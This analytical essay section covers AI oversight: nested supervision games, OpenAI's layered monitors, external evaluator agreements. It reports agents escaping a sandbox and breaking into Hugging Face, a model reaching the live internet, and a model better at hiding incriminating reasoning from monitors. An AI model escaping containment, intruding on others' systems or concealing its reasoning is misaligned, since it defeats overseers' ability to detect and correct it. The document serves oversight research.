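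When a monitor detects a fault in an agent's reasoning, the most direct response is to train the fault away, but doing so weakens the monitor. Developers can still correct the task or the grader that encouraged the fault.

### Whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one

A developer may also have to supervise a model more capable than any she trusts. One proposal is to do this in steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, and if this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of the next.

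*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats each step of oversight as a game between a supervisor and the model it supervises. It uses the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for the supervision game. The game rating stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again when further ability makes no difference. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore correspond to a smaller or larger gap in the game.

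"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" used four games to estimate how performance at oversight varies with general capability, then calculated how often nested supervision would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points in general capability. The estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for a deduction game called Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

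Each added step makes the gaps smaller but creates another chance to fail, and Engels and colleagues derive the best number of steps for different conditions. As a simplified example, suppose the total gap is 400 points, one point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the chain succeeds only if every step does. The last column adds a 400-point advantage for the supervisor at each step, which might be the case if checking were much easier than cheating.

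| Steps | Success with no advantage | Success with an advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Extra steps of supervision only do harm unless the supervisor has an advantage, in which case two steps are best. A long chain of supervisors is therefore worthwhile only for tasks that favour the supervisor, and a designer would have to find out which tasks those are.

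The success rates may be too pessimistic for some purposes, because a developer may need to catch a model only once. If a supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of detecting each attempt at sabotage, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 88 per cent chance of detecting at least one of twenty. This helps little if the first attempt could do serious damage, or if all twenty use a trick the supervisor doesn't know.

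Using a single number for general ability is also a large assumption, because a weaker model may have knowledge that a stronger one lacks. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, small models labelled training examples for larger ones. The small models scored an average of 79.2 per cent after training for the tasks. The larger models began at 75.1 per cent and reached 82.5 per cent after learning from the small models' labels. They gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes, even after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. This is the best evidence here that diversity makes supervision more useful. However, the larger models were only learning to answer questions, whereas the games of Engels and colleagues include an opponent that tries to win.

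### How OpenAI monitors its models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then greatly expanded its monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a series of increasingly thorough checks:

- Small classifiers look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity.
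- A second model reviews the recent reasoning and actions in anything they flag.
- If that reviewer is also suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can write and run code to do so.

Human responders receive the most serious alerts. As in Winston's robot, a quick check decides when a slow one is worth running. The riskiest activity, including the reinforcement learning of the newest models, skips the quick check and goes straight to the reviewer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models.

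OpenAI also checks its classifiers, which act as critics, by sending the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity they have passed. If the classifiers missed a hundred similar incidents, the sample would almost certainly include at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent), and OpenAI could estimate how often they fail. But any particular incident would have a 95 per cent chance of being left out, so the sample is a poor way to catch individual incidents that the classifiers miss. It also can't reveal an incident that the reviewer fails to recognise.

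The company tested the whole system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A replay has a known answer, like a planted error, but it is an easier test than a new incident because the designers had studied this one. A real case in September therefore adds valuable evidence. When a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

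Monitors of this kind rely partly on what a model writes as it reasons, and this writing has become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its reasoning and is better at controlling what it writes there. The news site Forkast reports OpenAI's scores for this control as 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded its monitors mainly in tests that instructed it to do so, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company calls for ways to audit models that do not depend on their written reasoning.

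The overview also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. This is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught 40. Flags would halve although misbehaviour fell by only a fifth. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to know what share of each model's misbehaviour its monitor catches, for example from cases that people have examined independently.

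OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run for a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in the aviation and nuclear industries, because new abilities can appear with each generation of models. The same difficulty affects evidence about evaluators. For instance, a monitor's catch rate on Sol would be a poor basis for a safety case about Astra.

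By November OpenAI had made more of this routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development and use, and that OpenAI assesses how easy the model is to monitor both during training and before release. OpenAI also uses several kinds of protection so that safety need not depend on any one of them. That is a sensible response to fallible monitors, but the company still has to find out whether the protections fail together.

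### Evaluators from outside the company

Another way to find shared errors is to bring in people who did not build the system. In July and August 2026, two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some staff, and found several weaknesses that OpenAI's own work had not removed. OpenAI said it had since corrected those that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The groups wrote a 61-page report for the company and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

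The review is good evidence that outsiders can quickly find faults in a monitoring system when they can see how it works. It is weaker evidence that the public can rely on the result, because the company controlled the evaluators' access and part of what they could publish.

In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives the evaluators access to models, code, training data and staff as each assessment requires, which is less than an employee's general access. An evaluator who has to request particular records may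 not know which ones would reveal a problem.

Under Apollo's agreement, a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. It may publish a finding based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can report the refusal.
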